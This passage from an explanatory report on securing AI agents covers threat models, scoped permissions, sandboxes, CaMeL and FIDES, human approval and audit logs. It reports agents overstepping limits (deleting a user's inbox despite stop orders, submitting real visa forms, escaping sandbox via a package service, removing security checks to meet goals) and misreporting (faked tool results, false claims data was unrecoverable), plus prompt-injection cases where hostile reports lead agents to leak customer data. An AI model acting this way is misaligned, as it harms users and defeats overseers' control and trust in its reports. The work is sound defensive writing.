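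Agents can also make small targets profitable to attack. Suppose a shop's customer list is worth $1,000 to a criminal, and an attack on the shop succeeds three times in ten. The expected gain is $300. An expert who needs 20 hours and values each at $50 would spend $1,000 worth of time and lose money on average. If an agent can make the same attempt for $100, the attack becomes profitable. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change isn't in doubt, given what agents have already done on simulated networks. Threat models should therefore assume that small targets will also face patient and fairly competent attackers.

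Defences that make an attack tedious, such as splitting information over many pages or hiding an address, worked because people get bored, and they will work less well against software that doesn't. A database that refuses a command is as effective as before against an attacker who has only the agent's permissions. Teams should also assume they have less time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack on it.

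The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's processes can outpace human monitoring. If a hijacked agent makes a tool call every five seconds and a developer takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent makes 120 calls in the meantime. A threat model that counts developer intervention as a defence should include how many calls the agent can make first and what the worst of them could do.

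### A new discipline or part of the old one

Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE and PASTA, a method built around simulating attackers, are inadequate for agents because they assume a fixed architecture. Bandara and colleagues argue that traditional frameworks don't effectively capture threats such as prompt injection. Both groups conclude that agents need their own threat-modelling method.

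The six agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* take a different position. They want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. AI systems run on ordinary hardware, use ordinary networks and face many ordinary attacks, so established principles such as least privilege and continuous monitoring still apply. Still, the agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes, and not all of these match STRIDE:

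| Risk class | What can go wrong | In the web shop | Closest STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent can do more than its job needs, or somebody else uses its identity | The agent's account can delete customers when it only needs to look them up | Elevation of privilege, spoofing |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only once | The agent keeps a permission that the developers withdrew that morning | Elevation of privilege |
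| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or somebody manipulates it | The agent removes a slow security check to speed up the order page | Tampering if there is an attacker, otherwise none |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | The triage agent invents an order number, and the maintenance agent changes that order | No single type |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why something happened | The log shows a deletion but not the report that led to it | Repudiation |

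The agencies illustrate this class of behaviour with an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Existing cyber security teams would recognise the danger of missing updates, but their usual threat modelling wouldn't cover the maintenance software switching them off.

The agencies largely accept this. In their guidance, they call traditional analysis of individual components "insufficient" for agents and recommend STPA with its security extension, STPA-Sec. They recommend a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. They also tell operators to use up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and ATLAS when modelling threats, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models concentrate on model flaws and may miss some attacks specific to agents.

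The two sides disagree less about methods than about who should use them, and on this the agencies have the better argument. When an agent finds an old deployment key, the problem is both AI behaviour and poor key management, and two separate teams could each leave it to the other. OpenAI's July responders didn't know about the agents' message board, which is a warning against splitting the work. Novack, whose company sells AI security products, also advises organisations to use their existing controls first and to reserve new research for the threats that need it. The critics are right that a team that only repeats its usual diagram will miss things. In the shop, the existing developers could keep the STRIDE table for ordinary attacks and apply STPA to the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting customers and deploying.

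The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before handing it to an agent. The shop's agent falls well outside these limits because it can query customers' data and deploy to the live site.

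If the shop complied strictly, it would give up the quick Friday-evening update that protects it from a newly announced flaw, and its competitors might not. But the agencies' advice is for the period before security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Agent threat models have had little testing, which is a good reason to think that this period isn't over. The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widening the agent's access in stages as evidence accumulates.

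Whether a task counts as low-risk also depends on the whole system. Sorting bug reports is low-risk if the agent can only attach labels to them, but not if somebody also gives it access to the customer table to check whether a complaint is genuine. The agencies want safeguards that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own. The shop also needs a rule that nobody on its staff connects the agent to a new tool or data source until the team has revised the threat model.

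## Limiting what an agent can do

The shop's rule about new tools binds its staff but doesn't constrain the agent. Training a model to resist injected text makes a bad tool call less likely, but if the model still makes one, something outside the model has to block it. Jha and colleagues found that most published defences for coding agents still rely on a model's judgement, and list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the field's open problems.

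### Permissions for one task

The maintenance agent's database account can read every customer's records, because a bug report might concern any customer. A task-scoped permission covers only the current task. For example, when a developer assigns the agent report 4127, from a customer who gets every order confirmation twice, an access service could issue a credential for that report alone. The credential would let the agent read accounts under that customer's email address and edit files in the order-email folder, and it would expire when the agent closed the report. The database would check the operation, the rows and the expiry time on each tool call.

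An agent's credential can limit it to one customer's details and prevent it from deleting anything. A command to delete records by surname then fails, and a stranger's instruction to export the customer table exposes one customer's details instead of 50,000.

An agent's permissions need to be checked again after it starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that kept relying on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker took over a third-party scheduling component connected to the agent and used the old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a new check for each request. The agencies advise using credentials that expire when the job ends, which seems especially useful for the shop's agent because it may work for hours.

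The check takes almost no time, but somebody has to know in advance what access a task needs. If the duplicate emails turn out to come from the login code, the agent has to request a wider credential and wait. Organisations often avoid such delays by granting broad access at the start, which the agencies call a common design error.

The shop could instead write rules in plain language, such as "never delete anything", and let a model work out which tools each rule covers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a classifier that did this from each tool's name and description. "Never" rules missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11 percent. When the classifier repeated the task on ten deliberately difficult tools,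 it gave five of them different action labels. All the descriptions were honest, so an attacker who wrote a misleading one might get past the rules more often. A rule that names the database operation itself, such as `DELETE`, avoids these classification errors.

Scoped permissions also fail when the harm lies within the scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents can stay within their permissions while exceeding the task. It also describes agents looking for another path after a refusal. That is useful if the agent can do the job without a sensitive file, but not if the person objected to the whole idea, which refusing one tool call doesn't make clear.

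### Sandboxes and allowlists

A sandbox controls which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. With a network allowlist, the agent can reach only the addresses on the list. These limits matter most for an agent with a command line, because it can run commands that nobody anticipated when writing the permissions.

The shop could give its agent a temporary machine with a copy of the repository, a database of invented customers, and network access only to the model's provider and an internal store of approved packages. The surname command would then delete only invented customers. A malicious package could run its installation script but would find no live deployment key in the build settings. The forgotten key in the old configuration file would still arrive with the copy of the repository, but the agent could not use it as long as the machine had no network access to the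 deployment system.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. A sandboxed agent also can't reproduce bugs that appear only with real customer records, unless the company lets some of those records into the sandbox.

Isolation tends to fail at the openings the agent needs for its work. The EchoLeak attack used an approved Microsoft domain, and OpenAI's agents got online through an internal package service. In both cases the permitted service could do more than the people who approved it had expected. The shop should therefore check what its package store can fetch and whether the agent can upload to it. The six agencies add that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents more access than the operator intended.

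A sandbox also doesn't check an agent's code for security flaws. If the agent builds an invoice page that doesn't verify that the user owns the invoice, the flaw leaves the sandbox as part of an ordinary code change.

### CaMeL: a plan that outsiders can't rewrite

Filters and training are meant to make a model ignore hostile text. Another approach, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside content, while a quarantined model reads the content but has no tools.

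Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this into CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an email assistant. In the shop, a developer might ask for the order history of whoever sent report 4127, to go to the support desk. The privileged model sees that request and the list of tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

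```
report  = get_report(4127)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the sender's email", report, type=Email)
orders  = get_orders(address)
send_message(to="support-desk", body=orders)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the report and stores it in a variable. The privileged model never sees the text.
2. The quarantined model reads the report and has to return something in the form of an email address.
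3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes two kinds, one recording where a value came from and the other recording who may read it. Because `address` derives from the report, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

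If the report contains an instruction to export the customer table, the instruction has no effect because the program has no line that exports it. A cleverer attacker might make the quarantined model return another customer's address. The unchanged program would then fetch the wrong person's orders. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's original pattern. The policy can prevent this by requiring that the address match the account that filed the report. Another policy can block writing data that only staff may read to a public folder, which would stop the address export.

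AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, travel, banking and chat applications, with attacks hidden in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of those attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

Newer tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when every agent ran it. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen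 any.

CaMeL improved security mostly for older models. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating plan from data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design on AgentDojo's chat tasks. Even with the policies off, every model resisted all 105 attacks under both designs, so AgentDojo has become too easy to show how much the policies add.

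CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. The orchestrator asked the database agent for information about job applicants, then passed a summary to the notification agent to send to a colleague. The summary included a malicious line from the database. The notification agent treated the summary as part of its user's instructions, so it wrote a plan that also emailed the data to an outsider. The shop's triage agent could pass on a hostile bug report in the same way. The researchers then sent instructions and data through separate channels, which stopped the remaining attacks but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

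### FIDES: labels that follow the context

CaMeL suits tasks that a model can plan without reading the data. An agent can't plan a bug fix this way, because it has to read the bug report before it can choose which file to open.

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), handles some of these tasks. Its planner works step by step, as an ordinary agent does, but the planner's context carries two labels. A confidentiality label records how secret the contents are, and an integrity label records how far the system can trust them. The system checks each tool call against the labels of the call's arguments and of everything the planner has seen (*SPA*, 2026). Once the planner has read untrusted text, the policy can block consequential actions.

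FIDES stores untrusted results in variables to keep the context trusted for longer. The planner can then ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, which in the shop might be which of five parts of the site the report concerns. An attacker could make the quarantined model pick the wrong part, but couldn't pass written instructions to the planner. Strictly speaking, the answer is still untrusted, but Costa and colleagues relax the policy for a yes-or-no answer because such an answer is unlikely to carry an attack.

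Their AgentDojo results, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, show what the checks cost:

| Share of tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the designs. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. FIDES recovers some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41 to 68 percent.

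The zero depends on favourable labels, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. The shop would have to label its own data without knowing where an attacker will write, and a wrong label could let an attack through. CaMeL similarly depends on correct tags. The two designs were tested with different models and set-ups, so the results don't show which is better.

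Neither design makes fixing bugs fully automatic. A model has to read the customer's description freely to write the fix, so the resulting code counts as untrusted. A sensible policy would block its deployment until a person had reviewed it.

### Human approval

Human approval is the only one of these limits that can block an action no rule forbids. But it takes attention and can be unreliable. Anthropic's testers stopped a plainly dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time.

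Developers often approve prompts without reading them because there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about coding agents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may be weak evidence that they wanted those actions.

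*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that designers should treat attention as a limited budget. It argues that a reviewer who has reached the three-hundredth request provides more oversight than one who answers five, but with a worse outcome. Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts alone may not help. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

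| How the group controlled the assistant | Average prompts | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model handled routine actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people in the second group for approval. They saw ten prompts and the first group saw eighteen, but they were no better at refusing the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. In the third group, people chose "ask me" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

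Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The accounts were imaginary, and Yan added people to the third group without random assignment, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the general finding that people approve many actions they never asked for.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so even careful reviewers can lack it. If the shop's developer sees only "Deploy version 212?", she can't tell that the agent saved a customer list in the public folder three steps earlier. A prompt that said "publishes one new file with 50,000 email addresses" would give her a chance to catch the leak.

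Several proposals aim to use people's attention better, though few have been tested on real teams. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions run, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. The same exploratory study suggests that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its requests less closely, so a team that relies on watching shouldn't assume its approvals are as careful as before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction, rotating people between tasks, and keeping the approver separate from whoever benefits from the approval, so that a developer waiting for a fix isn't the one who approves it.

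People in Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. If the shop's agent made 15 tool calls for each of 40 bug reports a day, approving all 600 calls at that speed would take 80 minutes and leave little time to read any of them. If the agent asked only about the 40 deployments, a person could properly review each one, but at five minutes each this would take longer, a little over three hours.

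Automated approval takes over most small decisions. The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers still let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, though according to the website Hyrax, the rate at which it caught them did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or when it has too little information about its environment, and recommends using isolated environments alongside it. Unlike a human reviewer, the classifier is not affected by boredom, but attackers can try to deceive it as they can any other model.

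Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, developers who use automated approval ship about 25 percent more pull requests. These developers may already have been the most active, and more pull requests can mean less review of each. For the shop, automated approval makes sense for commands inside the sandbox, while a developer's time is better spent reviewing deployments.

### Why enforcement has to sit outside the model

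Yan describes a researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was text in the context, which a model can fail to follow. A database set to reject deletions receives only the command and the credential, so it rejects the deletion whatever led the model to try it.

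*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) builds a complete design on this principle. The process that runs the model can't execute anything, and a separate process checks and carries out its requests. To test this boundary, Fokou bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The checker blocked 277 of them (98.9 percent) with its default settings and all of them with its strictest settings. Fokou was testing his own system, and some of its checks use a language model, which can be deceived in ways that a fixed rule can't.

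The boundary holds only if the agent can't change it. Fokou assumes that no attacker can alter the checker or the system that installs it. The shop could break this assumption by accident if it puts the rule requiring approval for the order page in a settings file in the repository, where an agent that edits the code could also edit the rule. The shop should keep the rule, and the credentials that can change it, where the agent has no write access.

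A wrong setting also takes effect regardless of the model's reasons. Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline, and the models' instructions could not make up for that mistake. The shop's developers should therefore try the forbidden commands themselves to check that they are blocked, after every settings change and not only after an incident.

### The shop with all four limits

Suppose the shop gives its agent a separate credential for each task and a sandbox with invented customers, tracks data flows, and has a developer approve every deployment.

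| Harm | Task permissions | Sandbox and allowlist | Data-flow tracking | Approval of deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surname command deletes 41,000 accounts | Stop it | Confines it to invented accounts | Misses it, since no outsider's data is involved | Comes too late |
| A bug report gets the customer list published | Cut it to one customer | Leaves only invented customers to publish | Stops it | Stops it if the developer notices the file |
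| The agent deploys with an old key | Miss it, because the key has its own permissions | Stops it | Misses it if the agent can run any command | Never happens, because the key avoids it |
| The invoice page lacks an ownership check | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it if the developer asks who may open an invoice |
| A false bug report loosens a discount rule | Miss it | Misses it | Can only hold the change for review | Stops it if the developer doubts the report |

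In the last row, a stranger reports that his discount code worked on his first order but gives an error on the second. His report contains no hidden instruction, only a request for a fix, as in any bug report. The agent finds the check that limits each code to one use, mistakes it for the bug and removes it. Its credential for the task covers the source code for discounts, and the edit breaks no rule. Data-flow tracking shows that the change derives from an outsider's report, but so do all the legitimate fixes. The developer who reviews the change sees a short, tidy edit with a customer complaint attached.

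Costa and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. Some attacks in their tests altered text without changing the agent's steps or exposing secrets. An email might, for example, make a summary come out empty. The researchers did not count these attacks as successful injections. That is a fair way to measure whether a policy holds, but a manager who reads the summary may still make a bad decision. CaMeL has a similar gap because hostile data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. If a plan refunds customers whose reports describe a damaged parcel, a customer who lies convincingly about damage will get a refund.

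Shops have always had to deal with customers who lie, but a person who handles many complaints may remember that discount codes were deliberately limited to one use. An agent has only the information in its context. The developers could write a test that fails if a discount code works twice, which would record the rule independently of how the agent interprets a customer's report. They would also have to review changes to the tests, because an agent that can edit the source code can usually edit the tests too.

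### Whether a limited agent is still useful

The shop owner might reasonably object that she bought an agent to save work and now has to define permissions, maintain a sandbox, label data and read 40 proposed deployments a day. Research partly supports her. In Costa and colleagues' test, the ordinary agent completed an average of about 84 percent of tasks, while FIDES with its checks on completed 50 percent. Inconvenient limits also encourage people to switch them off, as the users who approved everything automatically did.

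Supporters of strict designs accept part of this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Its patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and the researchers consider the loss of generality worthwhile. It probably is for the shop's agent, which only has to maintain one website.

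Better models should also reduce the penalty. CaMeL's was smaller with the strongest models, and FIDES completed more tasks with o1 than with GPT-4o. Some tasks will still fail because the checks are working as intended. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do. If the file contains a genuine bill, however, the customer loses out when the agent refuses to pay it.

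A more practical approach is to set tight limits only where mistakes are hard to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers can reverse unwanted effects instead of having to catch every error beforehand. Fokou's design saves the previous state before a destructive action for the same reason. With a recent backup, the shop can restore the deleted accounts after a short disruption, but it can't undo the publication of a customer list. Publishing therefore needs much stricter limits than editing code.

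The shop can also avoid some of the delay that approval would add. For an urgent fix to its PDF package, a narrow permission could let the agent install the maker's new version, run the tests and deploy without waiting for approval, provided it changes nothing else. The shop would then be trusting the package maker's account, and if an attacker took over that account and published a malicious version, the agent could install it just as quickly.

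## Identity, records and audit

If something goes wrong despite the limits, the shop has to find out what the agent did and on whose authority. This is hard if the agent was given an existing login, which is the quickest way to connect it. If the agent uses a developer's login, the database log will show that she deleted 41,000 accounts at 14:02, even if she was away from her computer. If it uses the shop's general account, which the website and the nightly clean-up script also use, the log won't show which of the three programs sent the command. The developers also can't cut off the agent without taking the website offline, because all three share a password.

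An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine proposes giving each agent a unique identity, with a named owner, a record of who approved it and a list of its credentials. This solves only part of the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

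Every entry in that log may be accurate. The agent's account did approve the payments, but investigators would also need to know who had authorised the agent to make them and what it had read just before.

### Passing authority to an agent and a sub-agent

In a delegation scheme, an identity service issues tokens, which are signed credentials that expire after a short time. Each token identifies both the person whose authority the agent is using and the agent itself. For bug report 4127, the steps could be these:

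1. A developer logs in and assigns the report to the maintenance agent.
2. The agent proves its identity with its own key. The service issues a token with the narrow permissions for this report, valid for two hours.
3. The agent starts a sub-agent to search the customer's order history. It exchanges its token for one that allows only reading and lasts ten minutes.
4. The database checks the sub-agent's token and logs the developer, the agent and the sub-agent with the query.

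At each exchange, the service records who received which permissions, who granted them and when they expire. The six agencies call this a recorded grant chain and want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

The agent should get only the permissions that the developer using it has, that the shop allows the agent, and that the task needs. An agent working for a trainee then can't deploy to the live shop, even if it may do so for a senior developer. This prevents the shop's own staff from using the agent to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves (a confused deputy attack).

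OAuth, the access standard that the Model Context Protocol now builds in, already has the parts for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation, where a program becomes indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, where it keeps an identity of its own. The sub-agent's token might contain this:

```
{ "sub": "developer-17",
  "scope": "orders:read",
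  "exp": 1794826800,
  "act": { "sub": "search-subagent",
           "act": { "sub": "maintenance-agent" } } }
```

The first `sub` is the developer whose authority is being used, `exp` is the expiry time, and `act` is the program acting for her. The inner `act` is the agent that passed the task on. Under the standard, the database may base its decision only on the developer and the current actor, and earlier actors are included only for information. An investigator can therefore see an untrusted agent further back in the chain, but the shop can't rely on the database to refuse the request because of it. The standard also lets the identity service decide whether each new token is narrower than the last, so the shop has to set that rule itself.

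The agent may pick up reports at night, when no developer has logged in. It then acts for the shop, and the token should show that. The customer who filed the report must never be the token's subject, because she has no authority over the database to delegate. The log should record her report as the trigger for the work.

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. The six agencies recommend a fresh cryptographic proof from the agent before every privileged call, so that a stolen token is useless without the agent's key. This doesn't help if a malicious package running on the agent's machine can use the key.

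Official work on identity for AI agents is at an early stage. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence on applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents. The centre took comments until 2 April 2026, and the project may lead to a demonstration.

### Identifying an agent to strangers

The shop's identity service works only for systems that the shop controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an agent used an outside system. Anthropic was testing a model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. An ordinary web form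 has no field for an agent to identify itself or its operator.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one session, with attached information that other parties can look up. It considers this most worthwhile for systems that can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth with a credential for the agent and a signed token that links the agent to its user.

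Both proposals depend on websites requesting the credential. An agent that operates a browser can look much like a person, so a site that makes identifiers optional will receive them only from well-behaved operators. Requiring identifiers would mean turning away everyone without one, including people who don't want a company to link their visits. The harness could attach the identifier to every request without involving the model. If it had done so for the visa forms, the department would at least have known whom to contact.

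### What a record has to contain

Suppose the shop's agent has its own identity but still has permission to delete customers, and it runs the surname command. These are the entries a useful record would hold:

| Part of the record | Entry for this action | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 14:02:07, ninth tool call in the task for report 4127 | Harness |
| Authority | Developer 17, through the maintenance agent, under grant 886 | Identity service |
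| Versions | The model's exact version, the harness version and the sampling settings | Harness and provider |
| Context | Standing instructions, report 4127 (marked as outside text) and the results of calls 1 to 8 | Harness |
| Tool call | The complete command, ending in `GROUP BY last_name` | Harness and database |
| Permission decision | Allowed under policy version 12, because the account may delete customers | Database |
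| Approval | None, because the policy didn't require one | Approval system |
| Result | 41,000 rows deleted, 9,000 left | Database |
| Closing message | "I removed the duplicate accounts." | Model |

With these entries, a developer can see that the agent looked at one customer's two accounts, then wrote a command that applied to the whole table, and that the policy allowed the command without approval. She can fix the policy right away, even if she never learns why the model wrote `last_name`.

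Without the context entry, the shop couldn't tell whether a hidden command in the report had caused the deletion. The cause helps decide whether the deletion counts as a control incident under NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026).

Records should include refused actions too. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists rejected tool calls among the evidence that operators should preserve under the October practices. A deployment with an old key looks routine on its own but suspicious right after three refusals. Infosecurity Magazine adds that a policy layer outside the model should make and record each permission decision. The model's later explanation of why an action was allowed is only an opinion and can't replace that record.

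### An agent's own account

The closing message in the table is worth saving and may be true, but it proves only that the model wrote it. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore his data, and some of OpenAI's agents faked tool results in July. The chain of thought can be useful to an investigator, but it also proves only that the model wrote it.

The row count is better evidence because the database produced it and the model couldn't edit it. The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and sending alerts when an agent's stated intention doesn't match its behaviour. For the surname command, it would be enough to compare the agent's description of its task, fixing one customer's duplicate emails, with the database's count of 41,000 deletions.

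Investigators increasingly use models to read long records, but a model from the same family as the agent could share its blind spots. The October practices therefore call for checking key facts with people and with models from other families, according to the National Law Review.

The harness's log is independent of the model only if the agent can't write to it. An agent with a command line on the machine that stores the log may be able to edit the file. The six agencies want agents isolated in environments where they can't write to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete log entries before it takes effect.

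### Detecting changes to the log

A hash chain lets the shop detect later changes. A hash function *H*, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. If *r_i* is the *i*-th record, the shop stores beside it

*h_i* = *H*(*h_(i−1)*, *r_i*)

so that each fingerprint depends on the record and on the fingerprint before it. Suppose a day's log has 600 records and somebody changes "41,000 rows deleted" in record 500 to "1 row deleted". The fingerprint of the altered record no longer matches *h_500*. If he replaces *h_500* as well, *h_501* stops matching, and so on up to *h_600*.

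Somebody who can rewrite the log can recompute all 101 fingerprints in less than a second. The chain is therefore useful only if a copy of a recent fingerprint is kept where that person can't alter it, for example in an account with another company that accepts new entries but no changes. If the shop sends the latest fingerprint there every hour, a forger can alter undetected only the records the harness has written since the last copy. The copies also reveal when somebody has cut off the end of the log. The chain alone would not, because the first 499 records of a valid chain also form a valid chain.

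But the chain protects whatever the harness wrote, even if a faulty harness recorded an approval that no developer gave. An action that never reached the log leaves no gap in the chain. If the agent starts a background script in its twelfth call, the script can keep changing the database for days without another tool call. The database's own log would show those changes, so the shop has to compare the two logs as well as protect them.

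### Reconstructing an incident

In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621 on a workshop that May with more than 400 participants. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. According to ExecutiveGov, the report warns that an agent's varying output makes incidents hard to reproduce, and that ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour. Participants wanted telemetry from the model's reasoning, common formats for describing incidents, and detailed records of models, data sources, identities and outside suppliers.

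Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, one of the workshop's speakers, warns in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that forensic work on agents collapses unless the operator has captured a "reproducibility envelope" before the incident. He presumably means the versions, settings and inputs that an investigator needs to run the agent again under the same conditions. Robert Saul, who runs incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, says in the same programme that this is not a new discipline and that organisations should apply their usual planning to new kinds of assets. Like Lambros, though, he wants organisations to prepare before an incident, in his case by identifying their log sources.

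A complete record lets the shop test what caused an action, as well as establish the sequence of events. Suppose the agent has exported the customer list after reading report 4127, and the developers suspect one paragraph in the report. They would learn very little from one rerun, so they can run the agent 100 times from the recorded context in a sandbox, then another 100 times without the paragraph. If the agent exports the list 60 times with the paragraph and never without it, the paragraph almost certainly caused the export. If the rates are similar, the developers should look for another cause, such as the standing instructions.

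This test needs the same model, which the shop rents. If the provider withdraws that version before the investigation begins, the developers can read the record but can't repeat the run. Under the October practices, laboratories should preserve weights, but a customer can't do so. Participants in NIST's workshop noted that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may hold the technical records that an investigator needs. ExecutiveGov reports that the participants called for contracts with audit rights, incident notices and commitments to preserve evidence. Shops have little power to negotiate such terms, so they will probably get them only if larger customers or governments make them standard.

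Lambros's employer sells agent security, and Internal Report 8621 mostly collects opinions. None of these reports measures how often missing records prevented an investigation. According to MeriTalk, NIST may update its log-management guidance to cover telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence from AI systems, but it has set no deadline.

### Privacy and cost

Disk space is the smallest part of the cost of keeping logs, and a small company can afford it. Suppose a task takes 15 model calls and the context grows steadily from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. If the harness saves the whole context at every call, it stores about 900,000 tokens, or 3.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. If it saves only what each call added, it stores 0.4 megabytes. At 40 tasks a day, a year's logs take up about 53 gigabytes with the first method and 6 with the second.

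The six agencies describe agents' logs as repetitive, loosely structured and partly irrelevant to oversight, which makes it hard to extract anything meaningful. A month of the shop's logs contains about 18,000 model calls. A reviewer needs to be able to search these by customer, command and refusal, and a few well-defined fields are more useful for this than the complete text.

The complete text is also a privacy risk. Bug reports contain names, addresses and sometimes passwords, and tool results contain whatever the agent looked up. An attacker who steals the log gets all of it in one place. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants thought saving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators conflicted with protecting the sensitive information in them. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October practices with their retention schedules and data-minimisation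 duties before an incident.

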